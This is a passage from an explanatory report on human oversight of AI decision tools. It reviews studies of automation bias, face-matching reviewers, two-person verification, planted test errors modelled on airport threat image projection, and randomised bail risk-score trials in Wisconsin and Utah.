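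The criterion of people working without AI was 1.16, so they wanted a good deal of evidence before saying a theme was present. A bare recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19. A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations lowered it by 0.21, and one with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. The exploration tools alone lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. So the recommendation seems to cause the drop, and adding tools to question it doesn't reverse the effect. With bare or explained recommendations, people also lowered their criterion further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles.

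Accuracy was similar in all the groups, so this doesn't show that hypothesis-driven support improves decisions, though twenty puzzles per person are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Leaving out the recommendation also deprives the overseer of correct advice, which is a large loss if the AI is much better than she is. It changes her job too, because she no longer has an output to override.

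### Deciding before seeing the output

A less drastic option is to withhold the recommendation until the overseer has given her own answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance. The later experiments by Agudo and colleagues on criminal verdicts also suggest that withholding helps, because wrong AI verdicts harmed people's judgments more when people saw them before making their own.

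As before, the risk is more false overrides. Suppose that deciding first had led the student recruiters to reject 70% of the wrong outputs instead of 61%, but also 27% of the correct ones instead of 22%. They would have relied less on bad advice, but their overall accuracy would have fallen from about 74% to 72%.

The measure also produces useful data. If the hospital stores the radiologist's first answer as well as her final one, it can count how often the tool led her from wrong to right and from right to wrong, without running a separate experiment. But the first answers are a fair baseline only if she takes them seriously, and she may not if she knows she can see the tool's answer right afterwards.

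### Warnings and training

Under the Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, presumably so that they discount the AI's output when they should. In some face-matching experiments, researchers went further and told people to ignore the output altogether. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports one such experiment. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary, correct AI labels improved people's accuracy whether they were told to use the labels or ignore them. People therefore still followed the AI when they were trying to ignore it.

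Italian police officers sometimes receive a similar instruction. Their face search system returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage that officers may be ordered to disregard. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, simulated the system with 180 untrained people. In each of ten trials, participants saw a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They could put any candidate next to the original. One group saw no percentages, another saw them, and a third saw them with advice to ignore them.

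The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although when the faces appeared one at a time, people advised to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons, compared with 27 for people who saw no percentages. People were more accurate when they saw the faces in a grid, answering correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% or 57% for the other two layouts. Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint about the Act's focus on awareness seems fair here, since rearranging the screen helped without relying on awareness.

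An instruction to ignore a score is not quite the same as a warning about automation bias, and a more specific warning might work better. A radiologist who reads "The tool misses bleeds on blurred scans" at least knows which scans to check more carefully.

Training with known wrong cases is meant to teach overseers what the AI's errors look like. The closest evidence comes from Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, which tested the opposite kind of training. People who practised with only correct labels and received feedback on their performance came to rely on the labels more, and then made more errors when wrong labels appeared. A hospital that introduces a tool with only correct examples may therefore be training its radiologists to miss the tool's errors.

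That is a good reason to include wrong cases, but it doesn't show how much they help. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same amount of practice and include errors in only one group's cases. If half the practice outputs are wrong, trainees may learn to expect errors everywhere and then reject too many correct outputs at work. A test after the course should therefore contain mostly correct outputs and measure the number of false overrides.

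### When people check faces that software has found

The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match makes sense only if people can tell true matches from false ones. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this at the Australian Passport Office in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). To find applicants who already hold a passport under another name, the office's software compares each applicant's photo with existing passport photos and shows an officer the most similar faces to check.

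The researchers made lists of eight faces from real passport photos and put an older photo of the applicant into half of them. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent. The 24 officers who checked such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, and the 48 students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and more practice in detailed comparison, scored 69.1%.

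Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and years in the job made no difference. The officers checked about 60 lists a day but may seldom have learned whether they were right. Live comparisons are also difficult. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers comparing people with photo IDs accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos.

The task is hard partly because the software is good at finding similar faces. It had searched more than a million passports for the faces most like the applicant's, so even the wrong faces on the list looked very similar to the applicant. A better search of a larger database will give the reviewer wrong faces that are even more similar.

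*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reports that face recognition software has improved greatly since 2015 and that many systems are now right more than 99.9% of the time. People still make errors on 10 to 30% of standard tests with unfamiliar faces. In the group's earlier work, people assisted by simulated software did worse than the software alone, because they overturned its correct decisions and missed its errors. Kokje and colleagues found that in every face-matching study they reviewed, assisted people were on average no more accurate than the AI. In their own experiment, however, 40 of the 94 participants were more accurate than the model when its accuracy was unlabelled.

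Conditions at work are often worse than in these tests. Stewart and Kukucka note that images from criminal investigations tend to be blurry, badly lit or partly hidden. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that reviewers rely more on the software when they are hurried. True matches, like AI errors, are also easier to miss when they are rare, and White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

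### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 75% of true ones. These rates are close to the averages of 20.8% and 74.5% in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), where 114 students did a version of the passport task with four faces per list.

If the police act only when two such reviewers confirm a match, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 20% × 20% = 4% of the false matches. That would be an excellent safeguard. But if the mistakes are related, the share is

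p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the rate at which each person confirms, and r is the correlation between their answers. It is 0 if one person's answer tells us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always agree.

| | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 | True matches confirmed, per 1,000 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 750 | 1.52 |
| Two, r = 0 | 40 | 563 | 1.91 |
| Two, r = 0.25 | 80 | 609 | 1.68 |
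| Two, r = 0.5 | 120 | 656 | 1.58 |
| Two, r = 1 | 200 | 750 | 1.52 |

Two people who verify a match separately, as Article 14(5) requires, can still make the same mistake because the same pair of photos misleads them both. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false matches are close lookalikes, and each reviewer confirms 80% of those but only 5% of the other 800. One reviewer then confirms 160 + 40 = 200 false matches, as before. Both reviewers confirm 128 of the lookalikes and 2 of the others, for a total of 130. The second reviewer has removed only a fifth of the first reviewer's errors on lookalikes, but nearly all of the other errors.

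The table also shows that requiring two confirmations makes the pair reject more true matches as well as more false ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the rule hardly improves sensitivity. Under the bell-curve model, a single reviewer who became strict enough to confirm only 120 false matches would still confirm about 633 true ones, compared with 656 for the pair. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, the pair would confirm 563 true matches, compared with 407 for a single reviewer who confirmed as few false ones, so most of the value of a second reviewer depends on independence.

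Information on the screen can remove that independence. In another part of their experiment, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned a biographical detail to each of three faces, and participants most often misidentified the person who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Two reviewers who read about the convictions would tend to accuse the same person. Stewart and Kukucka also describe a study in which fingerprint examiners received search results in random order. The examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top, whether or not it was the right one.

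An organisation could hide the biographies and scores, and shuffle the candidates differently for each reviewer so that list position doesn't bias both towards the same face. These measures don't help with true lookalikes, for which a second reviewer with a different skill may be more useful than another colleague from the same team. The specialist examiners in White and colleagues' study missed as many true matches as the ordinary officers, but were much less likely to pick the wrong face.

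Another way to combine opinions is to average ratings instead of counting yeses. Balsdon and colleagues had people rate pairs of faces from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match", then averaged the ratings of three randomly chosen people. The score was the chance that a matching pair got a higher rating than a nonmatching pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average of three people scored 0.941, compared with 0.873 for one person. Averaging keeps information that a yes or no leaves out, such as how certain each reviewer is.

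Choosing better reviewers also helped, though less. People who had scored well above average on face tests a week earlier got 77.9% of the lists right, compared with 70.5% for everyone. Averaging the answers of three of these people brought the score to 0.963. The best predictor of someone's performance on the passport task was their performance on the same task with different faces. The Act requires the two people to have the necessary competence, and a short test of this kind would be much better evidence of it than years of service.

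### How overseers experience the work

These experiments lasted about an hour, which is too short to show what happens when oversight becomes routine. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read anonymised chats and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

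In week 9, the researchers made six changes, including a filter for choosing which chats to review, a page for sharing chats with other tutors, and a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most but remained unsure whether their work mattered.

We can't tell from the study whether the changes improved oversight, because there was no comparison group, all six changes came at once, and nobody counted how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The study can support an account of why overseers might stop trying, which researchers couldn't get from a single laboratory session. The tutors also disagreed about what counts as a bad answer, and one noticed having objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Until somebody decides what the assistant should do, nobody can measure the share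 of its errors that tutors catch.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed their ideal interface on paper. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes, making sure borderline cases were graded fairly, and concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

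The first two approaches might well catch more errors, while the third would make the job more pleasant but leave the difficult tests unchecked. The tutors' filter may have the same problem, because it let them focus on the most stimulating chats, which aren't necessarily the ones in which the assistant did the most harm. Researchers could test whether the filter helps by giving it to half the tutors and comparing how many errors each half catches in chats where the errors are already known.

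## Planted test cases and simulations in the workplace

An organisation can also slip known errors into its overseers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. These planted cases test the actual staff and system together, at the usual pace and with the usual interruptions. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, although screeners look for weapons rather than AI errors.

### Fake weapons in real baggage

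Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the fake removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. Airports typically insert fakes into the images of 1% to 4% of bags and record each screener's hit rate, the share of fakes the screener catches. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

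*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether this score is meaningful. It covers four years of records from a European airport, with 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fake threat images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags.

They first looked at reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. The rest is luck, such as getting easy images. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how well one half predicted the other. Reliability rises with the length of a test according to a standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well:

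new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82.

About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 214 fakes on average.

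The test also became less reliable over time. In the last half-year, each screener needed to see 324 fakes for a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. The average hit rate had risen so far that good and very good screeners were hard to tell apart. The data can't show whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the fakes. They may have seen some images repeatedly, since the airport was only sure to replace at least 10% of them each year.

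Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on the fakes with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. When a screener's hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher. The score therefore helps predict real detection, but it overstates the detection rate, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items.

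Some fakes are too easy to spot because they are unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. By their ratings, 24% contained visible flaws, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. Screeners could end up looking for image flaws instead of weapons.

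The score also leaves out false alarms. The airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones. A hospital could do the same with archived scans whose diagnosis is known, pairing some with a correct AI output and some with a wrong one. It could then also measure how often staff override a correct output.

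### People miss more when there is less to find

Airports also use fakes because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too, and the targets they look for are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

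Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they report a target, or press "absent" out of habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

These experiments involved searching for objects, but a radiologist looking for the occasional mistake by a good tool is in a similar position. If the effect carried over in full, an overseer who caught 93% of errors in a study where half the outputs were wrong would catch only 70% when 1% were wrong. Part of that drop could be reasonable, because an overseer should want stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. But this doesn't justify a radiologist stopping halfway through a scan, because she then has less evidence to judge.

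Planting errors makes errors more common, which can distort the detection rate the test is meant to measure. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of scans and the hospital plants errors in another 4%. Its radiologists now see errors five times as often. If the hospital stops after two weeks, their detection rate will probably fall, and nobody will be measuring it. The hospital can either plant errors permanently, as airports do, or plant so few that they hardly change the overall error rate, though measuring detection then takes much longer.

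Permanently planting test cases might itself make people better at catching errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in another 50 trials, each with a T and followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

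A second experiment used two target letters, T and O. When every planted trial contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A third experiment, which tracked eye movements, used one letter in 80% of the planted trials and the other in 20%. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% overall, with no significant change in false alarms. The students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, but they didn't inspect more shapes. A hospital whose planted cases include only large missed bleeds therefore shouldn't expect its radiologists to get better at spotting small ones.

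Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

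More false alarms could cancel out the benefit. In the earlier example of a tool that is wrong on 1% of scans, if planted errors led the cautious radiologist to work like the less cautious one, her detection rate would rise from 37% to 60%, but the remaining harm to her patients would also rise, from 383 units to 497. A hospital that plants errors therefore also needs to check how often its radiologists reject the tool's correct outputs.

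### Simulated use of medical devices

Manufacturers test medical devices in simulations before they go on sale, because there is no ordinary work yet in which to plant test cases. The international standard for this process is IEC 62366-1, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises, according to Johner Institute. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains what the agency expects from the final test, called human factors validation. The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to align its terms with current standards. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that the expectations for validation have not changed.

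The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. People who represent the future users then carry out every critical task with the final version of the device. Conditions should be realistic, with dim lighting, several alarms or other distractions where these would occur at work. Participants get the same training as real users, followed by a break, because people forget some of what they learn. Nobody coaches them, and they don't think aloud, because real users don't do that at work. The manufacturer's own employees can't normally take part.

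At least 15 people from each distinct group of users should participate. Observers record every use error and close call and afterwards ask the participant what happened. Observation comes first because people often don't notice their own errors, just as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were confident in code with silent defects.

The manufacturer then looks for the root cause of each error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The manufacturer learns from the interviews that the options on the screen confused these three and two others who didn't make the error. It redesigns the screen and repeats the test. It can't just promise better training or a clearer manual without data showing that this would work. If serious errors persist, it has to show that it can't practicably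 reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Catching a false "no bleed" seems to qualify as a critical task for our head-scan tool, because a missed bleed can kill the patient. A provider could include wrong outputs in the simulation and find, for instance, that the highlighting draws radiologists' attention away from the rest of the scan.

The FDA intends the simulation to find faults in the design, however, and it doesn't measure a detection rate. The guidance cites a 2003 study of a computer program in which groups of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average. But the FDA also warns that no formula gives the right number of participants, because some problems are subtler than others and users differ in skill. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 21% chance of affecting none of 15 participants.

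A simulation also shares some weaknesses of laboratory experiments, because it is short and participants know it is a test. In another of the FDA's examples, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because he doesn't expect a test to contain expired components. The guidance treats this as an artefact of the test that requires no redesign. A provider can't excuse missed AI errors on the same grounds, because overseers at work don't expect errors either.

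### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that a hospital plants 29 errors and its radiologists catch all of them. If their true detection rate were 90%, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times, or 4.7%. If the rate were lower, the chance would be smaller still. The result therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a rate of p, the number of planted errors n has to be large enough that

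pⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a detection rate of 95%, that takes 59 errors without a miss. Each miss raises the required number. The last column of the table shows how many decisions the hospital would need to see that many errors without planting any, if the tool is wrong 2% of the time.

| Detection rate supported | Misses | Errors needed | Decisions needed at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0 | 29 | 1,450 |
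| At least 90% | 1 | 46 | 2,300 |
| At least 95% | 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
| At least 95% | 1 | 93 | 4,650 |

At a 1% error rate, the numbers in the last column double. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in all 1,450 cases to find the 29 in which the tool was wrong. Planting errors saves the most work by avoiding this step. It saves less time than one might expect, because at the airport's rate of 2.9%, 29 planted errors would still be spread over 1,000 decisions.

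Even a team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a miss doesn't show that the team's catch rate is below 90%. The hospital also has to decide in advance how many errors to plant, because if it keeps planting them until the team catches 29 in a row, even a mediocre team will eventually pass.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent, which is wrong if many of them come from the same person. Suppose half of the radiologists catch every planted error and the other half catch none. The hospital's detection rate is 50%, but a single radiologist tested 29 times would catch either all 29 errors or none. Testing 29 radiologists once each would reveal that the hospital misses many errors.

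Real differences between people are smaller, so repeated cases count for something, just not in full. If each person gets m cases, and r is the correlation between results from the same person, the number of independent cases that the results are worth is roughly

total cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If ten radiologists each review ten planted errors, the test produces 100 results. If r is 0.2, these are equivalent to about 100/2.8, or 36, independent results. The same correction applies to near-copies of one error, such as the run of errors from a new scanner described earlier.

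If the hospital only wants to know about one radiologist, it should use her cases alone. But ranking individuals fairly takes many cases. If another workplace resembled the airport, each person would need to see 214 planted errors, which at a rate of 2.9% would take about 7,400 decisions. A recruiter who reviews 20 applications a day would need well over a year to make that many. Outside high-volume jobs like baggage screening, planted errors are therefore more useful for judging a team or an oversight design than for judging individuals.

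### Objections and safeguards

One objection to planting errors is that it deceives staff. Airports partly avoid this by telling screeners that TIP monitors them, without revealing which bags contain fakes. A hospital could likewise agree on the practice with its radiologists beforehand and reveal each planted case as soon as they have decided it. Knowing about the planted errors may make the radiologists more careful. That would spoil a one-off test, but if the hospital keeps planting errors, the extra care becomes part of its oversight.

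Staff have more reason to object if the results affect their pay or position. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If a hospital did this with only a few dozen planted errors per person, it would often penalise radiologists for bad luck. Unless the scores also counted overrides of correct outputs, radiologists would have a reason to override more outputs, which would harm patients.

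Harm to real people is a more serious objection. Missing a fake gun is harmless because there is no gun in the bag, but a planted "no bleed" on a real patient's scan could delay urgent treatment. Using an archived scan under an invented name avoids this danger because no patient is waiting for the result. Similarly, an employer could use invented job applicants. If the error has to be in a live case, the software must hold the decision and restore the original output before anyone can act, whether or not the overseer notices the error. That mechanism could also fail, so nobody should use live cases where an action takes effect immediately, as with an insulin dose.

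Planted cases can also do harm indirectly. Hospitals have to keep them out of patient records, performance statistics and any data that the provider uses to retrain the tool. Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item isn't a fake may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A radiologist might similarly take "this was not a test" to mean that the tool was right. The feedback should tell her to treat the case as real and finish checking it.

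Overseers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. The best source of realistic ones is probably the tool's own past mistakes, preferably from other hospitals so that the radiologists haven't seen them. Staff can rate their realism, as the screeners did. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also want airports to continue covert tests, which also cover hand searches and other parts of the checkpoint's work. But planted cases can only contain known kinds of errors, so a good score on them is weak evidence that overseers would catch a new kind of failure.

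### Planted errors in AI oversight

Like AESIA and the EDPS, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends similar tests. Its *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This tests whether reviewers maintain a justified objection under pressure, which a count of detected errors wouldn't show.

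A limited search found no published results from planted errors in a deployed AI system in 2025 or 2026, though some organisations may use them without publishing the results. This is consistent with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which describes most empirical work on oversight as controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

Planted tests are also easier to design for airports than for many uses of AI, because everyone agrees on whether a bag contains a gun. A bank could plant a loan application in which the software has misread the applicant's income by a factor of ten, and any reviewer should object. A subtly unfair ranking of job applicants would be much harder to plant, because reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether it was unfair.

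## Field trials and natural experiments on real decisions

Researchers who plant a test case know the correct answer, but they may never learn it for a real decision. For example, if a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he comes to his hearing and whether the police arrest him again, but if she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases end up with a known outcome, or "label".

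Banks and employers have the same problem. A bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and an employer doesn't find out how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

### What the missing outcomes hide

Suppose a risk score recommends jail for 100 defendants. The judge follows it for 40 and overrides it for the other 60, whom she releases. The police later rearrest 12 of them. If we use rearrest as the reference answer, she caught the score's errors on the 48 people who were not rearrested, and the other 12 releases were false overrides. To turn these counts into rates, we would also need to know how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have avoided rearrest if released.

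| People in jail who would have stayed out of trouble | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 48/48 = 100% | 12/52 = 23% |
| 32 of 40 | 48/80 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| 40 of 40 | 48/88 = 55% | 12/12 = 100% |

The same court record could therefore come from either a judge who catches every error or one who is more likely to override the score when it is right than when it is wrong.

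The middle row uses a common shortcut, which assumes that the people in jail would have been rearrested at the same 20% rate as the people the judge released. The two rates then come out equal, whatever the numbers, because the shortcut treats the judge's choice among these defendants as random. It therefore can't be used to test whether she has any skill in choosing.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains why the shortcut fails. Judges may act on things the data don't record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they jail may differ from the people they release even if their recorded histories match. Judges may also sentence people to punish or deter, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction of crime may not have been meant as a prediction.

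### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, is a simple formula that uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without a deposit).

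In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and made the decision in all of them. The researchers also calculated the score for the cases where the judge didn't see it.

Randomisation lets us compare the number of mistakes in the two groups despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 don't. With the score, she releases 720, of whom 590 stay out of trouble and 130 don't. We don't know how many people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if she had released everyone, but because the groups were formed at random, that number, G, should be about the same in both. The judge then set unnecessary bail for G − 560 people without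 the score and G − 590 with it, a difference of 30 whatever G is. She also made 10 fewer mistaken releases with the score, so she made 40 fewer mistakes overall. We still don't know the total number of mistakes in either group, because that depends on G.

The calculation is correct only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant his score and that changed his behaviour, the calculation would be wrong.

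In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake for any of the three outcomes. Lee and colleagues report that the first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect.

The judge did take the score into account, however. In the published counts, the judge agreed with the score in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge released 57% of defendants without seeing it and 48% after seeing it. When it recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail on 15% without seeing it and 11% after seeing it. These changes offset each other, so the overall share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%.

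### What the judge added to the score

The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score, and the judge made the decisions in both groups, so it directly measures how seeing the score affected those decisions. To measure what the judge contributed beyond the score, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could only approximate this comparison. If the score recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome shows whether bail would have been unnecessary. Cases where the judge set bail as the score recommended don't affect the comparison, because the decision is the same either way. But if the score recommended release and the judge set bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done after an unconditional release. These were only 7% to 9% of cases, so the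 researchers could calculate the best and worst possible results and report a range.

Even allowing for that range, following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. The score recommended bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge set it. For violent crime, automatic decisions would also have been wrong more often overall.

The conclusion depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake, as in the calculations for the head-scan tool. For missed court dates, the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail did at least 1.63 times as much harm as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice if the ratio was at least 0.35. The data were inconclusive at lower ratios, and they didn't show the score to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

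This is some of the best evidence that a person can reduce harm compared with an algorithm acting alone, because it comes from real decisions and doesn't assume that the people the judge jailed resemble those the judge released. But the judge had a weak opponent. The county could have set the second formula to recommend bail less often, and might well have done so if the recommendations had taken effect automatically. A judge who improves on a formula with nine inputs also may not improve on a much more accurate system. (Ben-Michael and colleagues tried an open language model, Llama 3, with the same inputs, and it was also harsher than the judge.)

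### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. These judges decided online, without seeing the defendant, based on the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the score.

In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the score. When it recommended release, they released only about 20% of defendants without seeing the score and 28% after seeing it. In Wisconsin, the figures were 85% and 89%. Judges mostly softened the score's recommendations in Wisconsin and hardened them in Utah, so a finding about one court's judges is weak evidence of how judges elsewhere would use the same tool.

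Imai and colleagues also question what counts as a correct decision. The Wisconsin analysis counted bail as correct if the defendant would have offended after an unconditional release, but some defendants pay their bail and offend anyway. Imai and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of defendants: those who wouldn't offend either way, those who would offend either way, those whose offence bail would prevent, and those who would offend only because of bail.

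Nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail, so this approach must also assume that the researchers know everything relevant that the judges knew. That is unusually plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from. Even so, the verdict on the score depended on the values used in the analysis. Decisions made with the score looked better as the analysis gave more weight to the burden of bail itself, but for many combinations of values the data favoured neither using the score nor going without it.

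### Judges who depart from the score

Without a field trial, researchers can sometimes use courts' random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants and a lenient one releases 80%. Their defendants are similar on average, so if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release plus some others, the outcomes of those others show what the strict judge's borderline detainees would have done if released. Researchers still have to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

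Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare real bail decisions with a machine-learning model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants who faced minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants who faced serious ones. In simulations, the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These findings are almost the opposite of the Wisconsin result, and the quality of the algorithm is a likely reason.

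Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a setting closer to oversight, in which judges had a risk score and could override it. They reported in a 2023 working paper that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides by the 90% were no better than random.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. The sample contained only 62 judges, so these explanations are tentative. Still, both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, and only one used it well. A court that reported only the average effect of overrides would miss this difference, and might abolish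 overrides when it could instead train its judges or restrict who may override.

Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score in the early 2000s. As Lee and colleagues summarise the study, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The gains in public safety that the designers had expected didn't appear.

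Leniency towards the young may not have been a mistake. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. An analyst who scores overrides only by later crimes would count this leniency as bad prediction even if the judges knew the risk and accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. But they assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which is the shortcut in the middle row of the table.

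Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the falling use of the scores as reassuring evidence against automation bias, and it does suggest that judges weren't becoming dependent on them. But a judge who ignores a score also gains nothing when it is right, so low reliance isn't good oversight in itself.

### The child-welfare hotline

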